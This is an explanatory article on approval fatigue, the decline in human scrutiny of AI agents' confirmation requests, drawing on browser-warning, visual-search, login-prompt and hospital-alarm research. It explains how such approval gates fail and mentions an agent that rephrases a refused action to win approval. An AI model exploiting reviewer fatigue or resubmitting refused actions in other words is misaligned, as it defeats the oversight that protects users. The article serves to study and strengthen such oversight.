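# Approval fatigue: how frequent confirmation requests wear out human review of AI agents

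## What approval gates are for, and why repeated asking weakens them

Approval fatigue is the loss of scrutiny in people who answer many confirmation requests. The term now appears mostly in discussions of AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a user's goal over many steps. It reads files, runs commands and calls outside services, choosing each step based on earlier results. At some points the agent stops to ask the user for permission, for instance to delete a folder or send a message, and it continues only if the user agrees. The stopping point is called an approval gate, and the question is a confirmation request.

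Developers build approval gates because they cannot check everything beforehand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so someone has to judge its actions while it runs. The harms that concern them include deleted files, leaked private data and unauthorised payments. Of the safeguards in the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), only approval at run time pauses the agent and leaves the decision to a person. Most products in the survey request approval for individual actions. Manus, a general-purpose agent, does so for every terminal command, and ChatGPT Actions, which connects ChatGPT to outside services, does so for every call to a service.

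Guidance for developers singles out irreversible actions, meaning those nobody can undo without unacceptable effort or expense. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists sending emails, deleting files and making purchases as examples. Under its rule, the agent must consult a person if its chance of success looks too low, if the cost exceeds a spending limit, or if the action is irreversible. The agent therefore has to ask before deleting a file, however confident it is.

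A mistaken approval matters more when the action can't be undone. Suppose a coding agent rewrites a function badly and the user approves the change. A test may fail or a colleague may notice, and the version history still holds the old text, so the mistake takes an hour to fix. If the agent has instead published a password or wired money to the wrong account, the gate was the last check, and no later correction can undo the mistake. Whether an action can be undone depends on circumstances as well as on the kind of action. Deleting a file, for example, is serious only if there is no backup.

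### What one question is worth

A short formula gives the value of asking about one action. Let p be the chance that the action is dangerous, L the loss if a dangerous action goes ahead, r the catch rate (the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses) and c the cost of the interruption. Without a question the expected loss is p × L. With one, the dangerous actions that slip past the reviewer still do their damage, and the interruption costs something every time, so the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L + c. The difference is what the question is worth:

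value of asking = p × r × L − c

Suppose an action has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous requests, and each interruption costs 50 cents of working time. If the possible loss is an irreversible $5,000, asking is worth $9.00 − $0.50 = $8.50. If the user could repair the damage for $50, asking is worth $0.09 − $0.50 = −$0.41, so the agent should not ask. If the catch rate on the irreversible action falls to 5%, asking is worth $0.50 − $0.50 = $0, although the action is just as dangerous as before.

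Recent work on agents uses the same factors. *CASEL* (2026) multiplies the chance that a proposed action is wrong by the severity of its consequences, and also includes interaction cost and a class for reversibility. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) splits c into the interruption, which happens as soon as the question arrives, and the time needed to answer. c also has to include the lost work and delay from refusing a harmless action.

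*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) traces this kind of comparison to the value of information in decision theory and applies it to a robot that has failed at a task. The robot can make the repair its own diagnosis suggests or first ask a person, who answers correctly 80% of the time. A wrong repair adds 10 units of cost and a question adds 3. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 for acting immediately and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. If the diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the expected costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. If a question costs 10, it should never ask. The formula treats each question separately, but the catch rate can fall as requests accumulate, so each question can reduce the value of the next.

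### Hits, misses and the decision threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to sort yes-or-no judgements like the reviewer's into four outcomes. Here, the signal is a dangerous request, and refusing a request means reporting that signal. Refusing a dangerous request is a hit, so the catch rate is the hit rate. Approving a dangerous request is a miss, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. Approving a harmless request is called a "correct rejection", even though the reviewer approves the action, because they reject the idea that danger is present. A warning or request that a system raises over something harmless can also be called a false alarm. In that case, the system is the detector instead of the person.

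In signal detection theory, every request gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Dangerous requests give a stronger impression on average, but some harmless requests seem more dangerous than some dangerous ones. The reviewer refuses a request when the impression passes a certain strength, which *Beyond detection rate*, a paper that applies the theory to failing vigilance, calls the decision threshold, or criterion. The reviewer may therefore catch fewer dangerous requests because they have become worse at telling them from harmless ones, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or they may require stronger evidence before refusing, which reduces both hits (dangerous requests refused) and false alarms (harmless requests refused).

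In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, 20 are dangerous, a base rate of 0.2%. A careful reviewer refuses 90% of the dangerous requests and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 (hits) | 2 (misses) | 20 |
| Harmless | about 200 (false alarms) | about 9,780 (correct rejections) | 9,980 |
| Total | about 218 | about 9,782 | 10,000 |

Only 18 of the 218 refusals are right, about 8%. This reviewer stops nine dangerous actions in ten, but the approval rate of about 97.8% might suggest rubber-stamping, or approving requests without judging them, to someone who saw nothing else. A perfect reviewer would approve even more, 99.8%. Someone who refused 218 requests at random without reading any would also approve 97.8%, but would catch on average fewer than one of the 20 dangerous ones. The high approval rates of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's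 coding agent, could likewise come from careful review or rubber-stamping. Only a catch rate can distinguish the two, and measuring one requires requests that are known to be dangerous.

The example also shows why a good reviewer might drift towards approving more. Eleven of every twelve refusals are mistakes, and each mistake stalls a task. Suppose the reviewer responds by raising the threshold for refusal until only 0.1% of harmless requests are refused. If the reviewer's impressions of dangerous and harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, the catch rate drops from 90% to about 60%. The reviewer now stops 12 dangerous actions instead of 18 and raises 10 false alarms instead of 200, so more than half of the refusals are right. To the reviewer this looks like better judgement, but their ability to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones has not changed.

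### Four causes of missed dangers

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises responses to a US government consultation in which Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core weakness of approval gates. The term covers at least four separate causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Habituation is a simple form of learning in which the response to a stimulus weakens as the stimulus is repeated without consequence. The standard definition, which *Habituation to pain* quotes, excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles. The features of habituation that *Learning in Plants* lists fit confirmation requests well. Habituation sets in faster when the stimulus is weak or comes in quick succession. It also spreads to similar stimuli, so a hundred harmless requests in one style of dialog box can dull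 the response to a dangerous request in the same box. The response returns after a long pause, or when something strong and new appears.

A tired reviewer at the end of a long session may judge a request poorly even if it looks like nothing they have seen before. Redesigning the dialog box will not help much, but rest will, which is why Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks.

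Even a fresh, attentive reviewer may look less closely when dangerous requests are rare, and that can be reasonable. If 20 requests in 10,000 are dangerous, the odds that any given request is dangerous are 1 to 499. If a wrong approval is a hundred times as bad as a wrong refusal, refusing is the better choice only when those odds are above 1 to 100, so the reviewer needs evidence that raises them about fivefold. If one request in fifty were dangerous, it would be sensible to refuse by default unless there was evidence in favor of the action. Deadlines also encourage less careful review, because they leave less time for each request. Interviewees and survey participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described giving up on review because of time pressure, fatigue or information overload.

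The solution here is to change which requests reach the reviewer. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which the system refuses some actions outright, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends only the rest to a person. If such rules approved 9,000 of the harmless requests in the example, the same careful reviewer would see 1,000 requests and refuse about 38, and 18 of those refusals, nearly half, would be right. This gain depends on the rules not approving any dangerous requests.

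Finally, over-trust is a mistaken belief about the machine. Mitchell and colleagues describe automation bias, in which people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and a related complacency towards automation. They also note that people agree more readily with a system when they see its decision before forming their own. Confirmation requests create this situation because they present an action the agent has already chosen. Over-trust can be present at the first request, before any repetition. It differs from the response to a low base rate because the reviewer's estimate of the risk is wrong. A reviewer who knows that one request in 500 is dangerous and reads accordingly is responding to the actual risk, but an over-trusting reviewer might believe the rate is one in 50,000 because the agent's explanations are fluent.

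### Searching for rare targets

The best-known laboratory evidence on low base rates comes from visual search. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had 12 observers look for tools among other everyday objects, in displays of 3 to 18 items, and varied how often a tool was present. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, a condition in which each observer worked through 2,000 displays. Wolfe and colleagues explained this low-prevalence effect by a quitting threshold, the point at which a searcher gives up and answers "no". When "no" is nearly always right, the threshold drops, and observers stopped searching in less time than they needed on average to find a tool. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, noted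 that rarity usually lowers false alarms along with hits, which suggests that observers also apply a stricter decision threshold, in addition to searching for less time.

Two years after the original experiment, Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, disputed that observers had failed to see the tools. They repeated the task with 20 people and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. The group without the key missed 10% of tools when tools appeared in 50% of displays, 19% when they appeared in 10%, and 31% when they appeared in 2%. The group with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Many observers had noticed the tool a moment after pressing "no". If an AI agent's action is irreversible, a user who realises the mistake half a second after clicking "approve" can't correct it, like the group without the key, unless the system waits before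 it acts.

Correction is probably only part of the answer. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe count early quitting, a shifted threshold and slips of the hand among the causes of the low-prevalence effect, and slowing people down or letting them correct themselves reduces it without removing it. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T on 10% or 50% of trials, and asked them after a quarter of the trials whether their thoughts had been on the task. Once the analysis took mind wandering into account, the rarity of the target added little to the prediction of misses. Dewis and colleagues don't conclude that rarity has no effect of its own, since the competing statistical models were often close and two decades of other work point the other way. Their result does suggest that a low base rate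 causes some misses by boring people, which would make a reasonable response to rarity harder to distinguish from inattention in practice than in theory.

People who review an agent's actions mostly read text rather than search pictures, so the comparison with visual search is close when a harmful fragment sits inside a long command and looser when the request is a one-line question. The tendency to miss rare targets does persist outside the laboratory. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, and later had six radiologists read all 100 in a single session. Radiologists missed cancers more than twice as often in the normal work, where cancer is rare, as in the session where half the cases had it.

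That study matters for measuring a reviewer's catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer finds. But planted errors raise the base rate, and a reviewer who meets them often will do better in the test than in daily work. Planting only a few keeps the conditions realistic but makes the estimate rough. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 68% to 99%. Evans and colleagues spread their 100 cases over nine months to avoid noticeably raising the share of cancers.

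## Browser security warnings and login prompts

Web browsers required ordinary people to judge danger long before AI agents did. When a browser detects a possible attack, it stops loading the page and shows a full-page warning. The user can turn back or continue to the site, so the warning works as an approval gate. By 2013 many security experts believed that hardly anyone heeded these warnings. In a 2009 laboratory study, 90% of the participants using Internet Explorer 7 clicked through a warning on their bank's website.

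Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked that belief against everyday browsing. People in a laboratory want to finish the task and tend to feel safe. When other researchers repeated the 2009 study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them. Akhawe and Felt instead used telemetry, the usage data that Firefox and Chrome collect from people who agree to share it, covering 25.4 million warnings from May and June 2013. Malware warnings are for sites that may infect the computer, phishing warnings are for sites that imitate others to steal passwords, and SSL warnings appear when the browser can't verify a site's certificate, the digital document that proves the site's identity. The table gives the clickthrough rate, the share of warnings after which the user continued to the site.

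| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For malware and phishing, these figures approximate a catch rate. Both browsers used the same Google list of dangerous sites, and Akhawe and Felt treat its false alarms as negligible, so nearly everyone who clicked through was heading for a dangerous site. Users turned back after about 93% of Firefox's malware warnings and 77% of Chrome's. The share of Chrome's malware warnings that users clicked through also varied between 11% and 25% from week to week. Akhawe and Felt suspect this was because Chrome, unlike Firefox, showed the warning when a well-known site loaded a single bad advertisement, and users trusted the site more than the warning.

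The SSL figures don't measure how often users catch attacks, because a badly configured server produces the same warning as an attack and the browser usually can't tell them apart. Earlier research found that a fifth of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered a false warning. Chrome's 70% may therefore consist largely of correctly dismissed false alarms.

Browser warnings were also rare. Chrome installations that showed any SSL warnings averaged fewer than four each in about five weeks. A coding agent that asks before every command can send that many requests in a few minutes. Malware warnings had high catch rates, but they were both rare and nearly always right, and few confirmation requests from agents are rare or nearly always right.

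### Signs of fatigue in the browser data

Users clicked through the most common type of SSL warning in Chrome fastest and most often, a pattern that Akhawe and Felt interpreted as fatigue. Certificates from an issuer the browser doesn't recognise caused 56% of these warnings, with a clickthrough rate of 82%. Certificates with the wrong site name caused 25%, with a rate of 63%, and expired certificates caused 18%, with a rate of 57%. Users clicked through about half of the unknown-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for wrong names and 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

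These errors also differed in more than frequency. An expired certificate can surprise someone who used the site without trouble the week before, whereas an unknown issuer causes a warning on every visit. Chrome at that time did not save users' decisions, while Firefox by default saved an exception permanently. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. In Firefox this user sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome the same user sees ten warnings and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%.

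Extra clicks did little to make users reconsider. Firefox users needed three clicks to get past an SSL warning, and 85% of those who reached the last dialog confirmed it. Chrome users clicked through malware and phishing warnings at higher rates than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then carry out the decision, regardless of how many clicks it takes. If so, adding an "Are you sure?" prompt after an AI agent's confirmation request would provide little extra protection.

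The placement of information seemed to matter. Chrome named the type of error in the main text of the warning, and clickthrough rates differed by 24 percentage points between types. Firefox showed the type only in its last dialog, where confirmation rates hardly varied by type. Chrome users opened the links to further explanation for only 1.6% of SSL warnings. Users will probably also overlook the dangerous part of a command if a confirmation request hides it behind "show more".

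### How fast attention falls

Telemetry records clicks, but not whether anyone looked at the warning. To study this, a group centred on Brigham Young University used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that the response in visual-processing areas dropped sharply on the second exposure to a warning and kept falling after that. They also tried a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time it is shown. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, reported two tests of this design, one with 25 people in a scanner and one with 80 people at their own computers, where mouse movements served as a measure of attention. People habituated less to the changing warnings in both tests.

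Each of these experiments took place in a single session, so they couldn't show whether attention returns after a break. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half appeared with a symbol, a red background, or one of two animations. Vance and colleagues used new software pictures each day as a baseline to separate habituation from tiredness.

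An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one point. The average per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced the count by about a quarter of a fixation, and a night without warnings restored a little over a third of one. A warning seen four times in a session lost roughly three quarters of a fixation and regained about half of that by the next day. The brain scans also showed overnight recovery until the fourth day, but no significant recovery on the fifth. Changing a warning's look slowed the loss of fixations by about a third within a session and about a fifth across days, but didn't improve the overnight recovery.

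Paying less attention to a warning does not necessarily lead to worse decisions, because a user may recognise it at a glance and still refuse. Vance and colleagues tested this in a three-week field experiment with 102 students, who used their own phones. The students believed they were testing an independent app store and were asked to install and rank three apps every weekday. Before each installation, the store showed the permissions the app requested. The students had been told to refuse any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a credit card, and had passed a quiz on those four.

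At the start, both groups of students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warning always looked the same refused 55%, and students whose warning kept changing refused 76%. These figures are true catch rates because refusing was the known right answer for every risky app. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, far fewer than the participants in the scanner saw. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each additional warning that looked the same lowered the odds of refusal by about 2.7%. Ignoring overnight recovery, the 71 warnings an average student saw would lower a catch rate of 89% to 54%.

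The low-prevalence effect can't explain this decline, since more than a third of all the apps were risky. But installing a risky app never did any harm, so the students may have learned that the danger wasn't real. Vance and colleagues reply that students who saw changing warnings also came to no harm, yet kept refusing more often. That is a good argument that habituation caused the gap between the groups, but it leaves open how much of the drop from 87% to 76% came from the absence of consequences. Refusing an app also meant looking for another one, which gave tired or bored students a reason to give in. And because the analysis covered only risky apps, we can't tell whether the students became worse at spotting danger or more willing to install any app.

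Three weeks is also a short trial for a design that depends on novelty. Vance and colleagues prepared 16 versions of the warning and introduced four new ones every four days. An agent that sends a hundred requests a day would use up that supply much sooner.

### When ordinary notifications dull warnings

Users also see many dialogs unrelated to security, and software companies encourage developers to make all dialogs look alike. Because habituation spreads to similar stimuli, users might already be habituated to a security warning the first time they see it. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 600 people recruited online. Participants had ten seconds to classify each picture of Batman as a photograph or an animation. After each picture, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue".

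A security warning replaced the notification after the first picture for half of the participants and after the fifteenth for the other half. Each person saw one of four warnings, which resembled the score notification to different degrees, or a picture of a yellow duck. The table shows how many people accepted each warning, calculated from the odds that Vance, Eargle and colleagues report.

| Warning | Similar to the notification? | Accepted after 1 picture | Accepted after 15 pictures |
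|---|---|---|---|
| Website asks for the user's location | Very | 25% | 46% |
| Website asks to install a browser add-on | Fairly | 25% | 39% |
| Browser offers to save a program | Little | 3% | 3% |
| Browser offers to open a spreadsheet with macros | Little | 13% | 8% |

The duck was a control for tiredness. People who saw it after 15 pictures dismissed it no faster than people who saw it after one, so participants hadn't simply started clicking faster on everything. They did move the mouse and react faster for the two warnings that resembled the notification.

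With about 60 people per table entry, the increase for the add-on warning only just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test. The warnings also concerned different actions. Saving an unknown program alarmed people from the start, which may have done as much as the warning's unfamiliar look to keep them from ignoring it. A cleaner test would put the same question in a familiar and an unfamiliar dialog. Vance, Eargle and colleagues add that participants may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

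A later paper under the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), returned to the question in two field experiments and one fMRI experiment. It reports that habituation to notifications carries over to warnings, and that the effect weakens if warnings look different from notifications or require a different kind of interaction. It also reports that the carry-over is unconscious and can affect even people who know which is which. This is a reason not to use the same dialog box to confirm both routine and dangerous actions. It also suggests that training people to recognise dangerous requests won't be enough.

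### Users' own reasons for going on

The experiments show that repetition weakens people's response to a warning, but not how much this explains why people click through warnings in everyday browsing. Reeder and colleagues (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. The users gave many reasons for their responses, which varied with the situation. Reeder and colleagues found no single dominant problem, such as habituation, that kept people from deciding well, and concluded that further improvement would have to come from correcting many smaller misunderstandings.

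An older laboratory study by Krol and colleagues (2012) points the other way. In it, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings. Newer warnings are better designed, which may explain part of the difference. Self-reports are also a weak measure here, since people can't report a process they aren't aware of. On the other hand, people in the scanner studies saw more warnings in half an hour than most browsers show in months. The field results are easier to reconcile. Akhawe and Felt found that most users heeded malware warnings when they saw a few warnings a month, while the students in the app experiment, who saw almost five a day, grew much less careful within three weeks. The two settings differ in many other ways, so this doesn't establish a safe number of requests.

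Herley argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users can be rational to reject security advice, because following it takes effort every time and may bring any one user little benefit. The formula for the value of asking shows when this holds for a warning. Suppose reading an SSL warning properly takes 30 seconds, worth about 17 cents at $20 an hour, and an attack would cost the user $1,000. If one warning in 100,000 signals an attack, reading saves at most one cent on average, so ignoring the warning is sensible. If one in 1,000 does, reading saves up to a dollar on average and is worth the time.

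Users in the browser study behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts, clicking through far more of the SSL warnings, which are often wrong, than of the malware and phishing warnings. But the reasoning covers only the user's own loss. A developer who approves a command without checking it saves a few seconds, but if the command leaks customers' data, most of the harm falls on the customers. Skipping the check may therefore be rational for the developer even when it leaves people worse off overall.

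One way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask the same question less often. *A Week to Remember* (2016) examined how long a browser should remember that a user has dismissed a certificate warning. The eight major browsers used four different policies. Repeating a warning that the user correctly dismissed as a false alarm damages trust in the browser and gives no protection, but if the dismissal was a mistake, remembering it permanently means the user is never warned again. *A Week to Remember* compared six policies in a field experiment over several months and found substantial differences between them. An agent's "always allow" button also creates a standing rule, which raises the same question of when the permission should expire.

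### Dialogs that force attention

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues set out to design security dialogs that make genuine risks harder to ignore, and they needed to measure whether people were still reading them. Vance and colleagues summarise two of these online experiments. In 2013, participants answered the same dialog many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In 2014, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues varied how often people saw the dialog before the change, and showing it more often cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third.

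An agent's requests can change in this way, for instance when the ninetieth command shown in a familiar dialog box deletes a different folder. A forced-attention dialog stops the user from answering until they have dealt with the part that matters, perhaps by typing the folder's name. This differs from the extra clicks that failed to deter browser users, which a person can make without reading anything.

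If users must type a name to approve every request, harmless requests are delayed as much as dangerous ones. Suppose that typing the name takes five seconds, worth five cents at $36 an hour, and that 0.2% of requests are dangerous. If a wrong approval causes an irreversible loss of $5,000, each percentage point added to the catch rate is worth ten cents per request, so the typing pays for itself if it raises the catch rate by half a point. If the user could repair the damage for $50, the catch rate would have to rise by 50 points. The typing is therefore worth requiring for the few actions that nobody can undo, but wasteful as a general habit. Requiring it every time would also make it routine, and users might learn to copy the name without thinking.

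### Repeated login requests

Login prompts add an attacker who can choose how often the user has to answer. After the password is entered, many services send a request to the account holder's phone and complete the login only if the holder taps "approve". Someone who has stolen the password can trigger this request repeatedly. In 2022 an attacker got into Uber's systems this way, when a contractor who had at first refused the requests eventually accepted one.

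Repeated login requests help the attacker even if the user's attention never weakens, because a single approval is enough. If a person refuses each request with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, 20 requests give the attacker a 64% chance of getting in. At 99%, the chance is still 18%. Real answers aren't independent. Some people become suspicious and refuse more firmly, while others approve to make the phone stop or because they mistake the requests for a technical fault. Limiting the number of requests helps in either case.

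Number matching, which became the standard defense against these attacks, replaces the "approve" button with a number that the account holder must copy from the login screen into the phone app. Someone who didn't start the login has no number to enter, so a careless tap can't let the attacker in. This still fails if the attacker persuades the account holder to enter the number, for example by posing as technical support.

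Many services email users after a login from a new device or place. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) notes that users have to judge whether the login was legitimate from the browser, operating system, approximate location and time. They can get this wrong if a relative has used a shared account, and the technical language can overwhelm them. Number matching spares the account holder most of this work, because being able to see the number is good evidence that the login is their own.

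Number matching would protect an AI agent's approval gate much less than it protects a login. Copying a number from the login screen to the phone shows that the same person is at both, which removes most of the risk when the danger is a stranger trying to log in. An agent's user normally did start the session, and the danger lies in what the agent is about to do. Copying a number would prove that the user is present and awake, but not that they have understood the command. Repeated requests are a risk in both cases. When an agent is refused and then proposes much the same action in other words, the user has another chance to approve it by mistake, so a refusal needs to cover later variants of the request too.

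## Hospital alarms and prescribing alerts

Nurses and doctors dealt with constant machine warnings long before anyone used AI agents, and missing one can kill a patient. A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, breathing or blood pressure looks abnormal, and a nurse decides whether to go and look. Prescribing software shows an alert when a doctor's order seems dangerous, and the doctor changes the order or overrides the alert. The prescribing alert is an approval gate, and overriding it amounts to approving the request. A monitor alarm isn't a gate, because the patient's condition keeps changing whether or not the nurse responds. But a nurse who ignores a real alarm makes much the same mistake as a user who approves a dangerous action without reading it.

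*Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, lists 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. A US Food and Drug Administration database held reports of 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010. One man died in 2010 after his monitor signalled a racing heart and falling blood oxygen. Staff responded only after an hour, when a more urgent alarm indicated that he had stopped breathing.

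These reports can't show how often alarm fatigue kills, because hospitals report voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns against using them to draw conclusions about frequency. It names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it. Its counts for other causes, which can overlap, include 36 events in which someone had wrongly turned an alarm off, 30 with an absent or inadequate alarm and 25 in which staff couldn't hear the alarm everywhere. Fatigue may explain why people turn alarms off, but it doesn't explain missing alarms.

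For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms of six heart-rhythm types against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. They checked only one alarm in 200, and 45% of those came from a single patient whose weak electrical signal caused software errors. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the checked alarms from other patients were false too.

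An alarm can be correct and still need no response, so many hospital studies count "non-actionable" alarms instead of false ones. Of the alarms that the nurse scientists checked, 3,861 were for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly heart rhythm, and 502 of those were real. One patient, whose implanted device stopped every episode, had 334 of the real ones. Among the remaining 3,527 alarms, only 12 marked an episode lasting 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment, and all 12 episodes were life-threatening. The base rate of these episodes was therefore about 0.3%, close to the 0.2% in the earlier example of 10,000 requests.

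*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that manufacturers deliberately set alarms to a low specificity, so they go off for many harmless changes. This threshold is sensible for a manufacturer weighing a missed cardiac arrest against a needless beep, but it doesn't account for how each needless beep affects the nurse's response to the next alarm.

### Slower responses after many alarms

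Bonafide, Lin and colleagues measured that effect in a children's hospital for their 2015 paper, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. Of the alarms for clinical conditions, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward. For each potentially critical alarm that went off when no clinician was in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to half of the alarms, and to 90% of them.

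| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half | Intensive care: nine in ten | Ward: half | Ward: nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the typical response became ten times slower. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower, and nurses left some alarms for an hour. The row for 80 or more alarms is based on only 27 responses in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and the difference between the two higher categories was not statistically significant.

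When each nurse was compared only with themselves, responses were also slower after more alarms. Since nearly every nurse was filmed with a single patient, this mostly compares noisy and quiet stretches of one session. It rules out the explanation that slower nurses had noisier patients, but not explanations that involve changes during the session. For example, a nurse who is busy with another child may respond late and leave a loose sensor unfixed, so the slow response causes more alarms. Or the nurse may have learned that this child's sensor is unreliable, in which case responding more slowly is reasonable because few of the alarms are real. Bonafide and colleagues say that their sample was too small to adjust for workload or illness, and call the result consistent with alarm fatigue without claiming to have proved it.

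Their later video study supports the idea that slow responses have several causes. Response times varied with the hours a nurse had worked, the severity of the patient's condition, the number of patients per nurse, and physical and mental fatigue, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports that nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond and that less than 1% of the alarms were actionable.

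### Workload or repetition

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate these causes for prescribing alerts. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The software showed these clinicians about 1.27 million reminders, such as to offer a vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and fewer than 1% of the drug warnings led to a change.

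The acceptance rate for reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder per appointment. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Repeats made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings. Clinicians who saw more patients or had more appointments were no less likely to accept an alert.

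If these associations are causal, extra reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians act on, which is the basic argument for a request budget. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per appointment and accepts 20% of them would act on 0.6 per appointment. With five reminders, the acceptance rate would fall to 9.8%, and the clinician would act on 0.49.

But the comparison is between clinicians, and ignoring reminders could be the cause of the repeats rather than the result. A reminder that a clinician ignores probably comes back at the next appointment, so clinicians who ignore more reminders will also see more repeats. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it the first time. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Earlier research, which Ancker and colleagues summarise, is also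 divided, and a well-known review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override.

Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation, which they call desensitisation, but they could follow only six new reminders. Acceptance of the flu vaccination reminder fell after an early peak, but many patients had already had the vaccine by late in the season. The other five reminders showed no such pattern.

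This is weak evidence against habituation. These clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year, and habituation spreads to similar stimuli, as the browser experiments showed with ordinary notifications. Their attention to a new reminder in a familiar format may therefore have already fallen as far as it will. Another study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

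Overriding an alert isn't always a mistake. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand, so they measured how often clinicians overrode alerts, not how often they caught real problems. Doctors who override almost every drug warning might be doing so without thinking, or might know that their patients have taken the drugs together safely for years. The nurse practitioners in the study were more than four times as likely as the doctors to accept a drug warning, but the records don't show which group was right more often.

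Timing may explain part of the low acceptance. The reminders in this study usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts at that moment because they had opened the record for some other purpose.

### Fewer alarms

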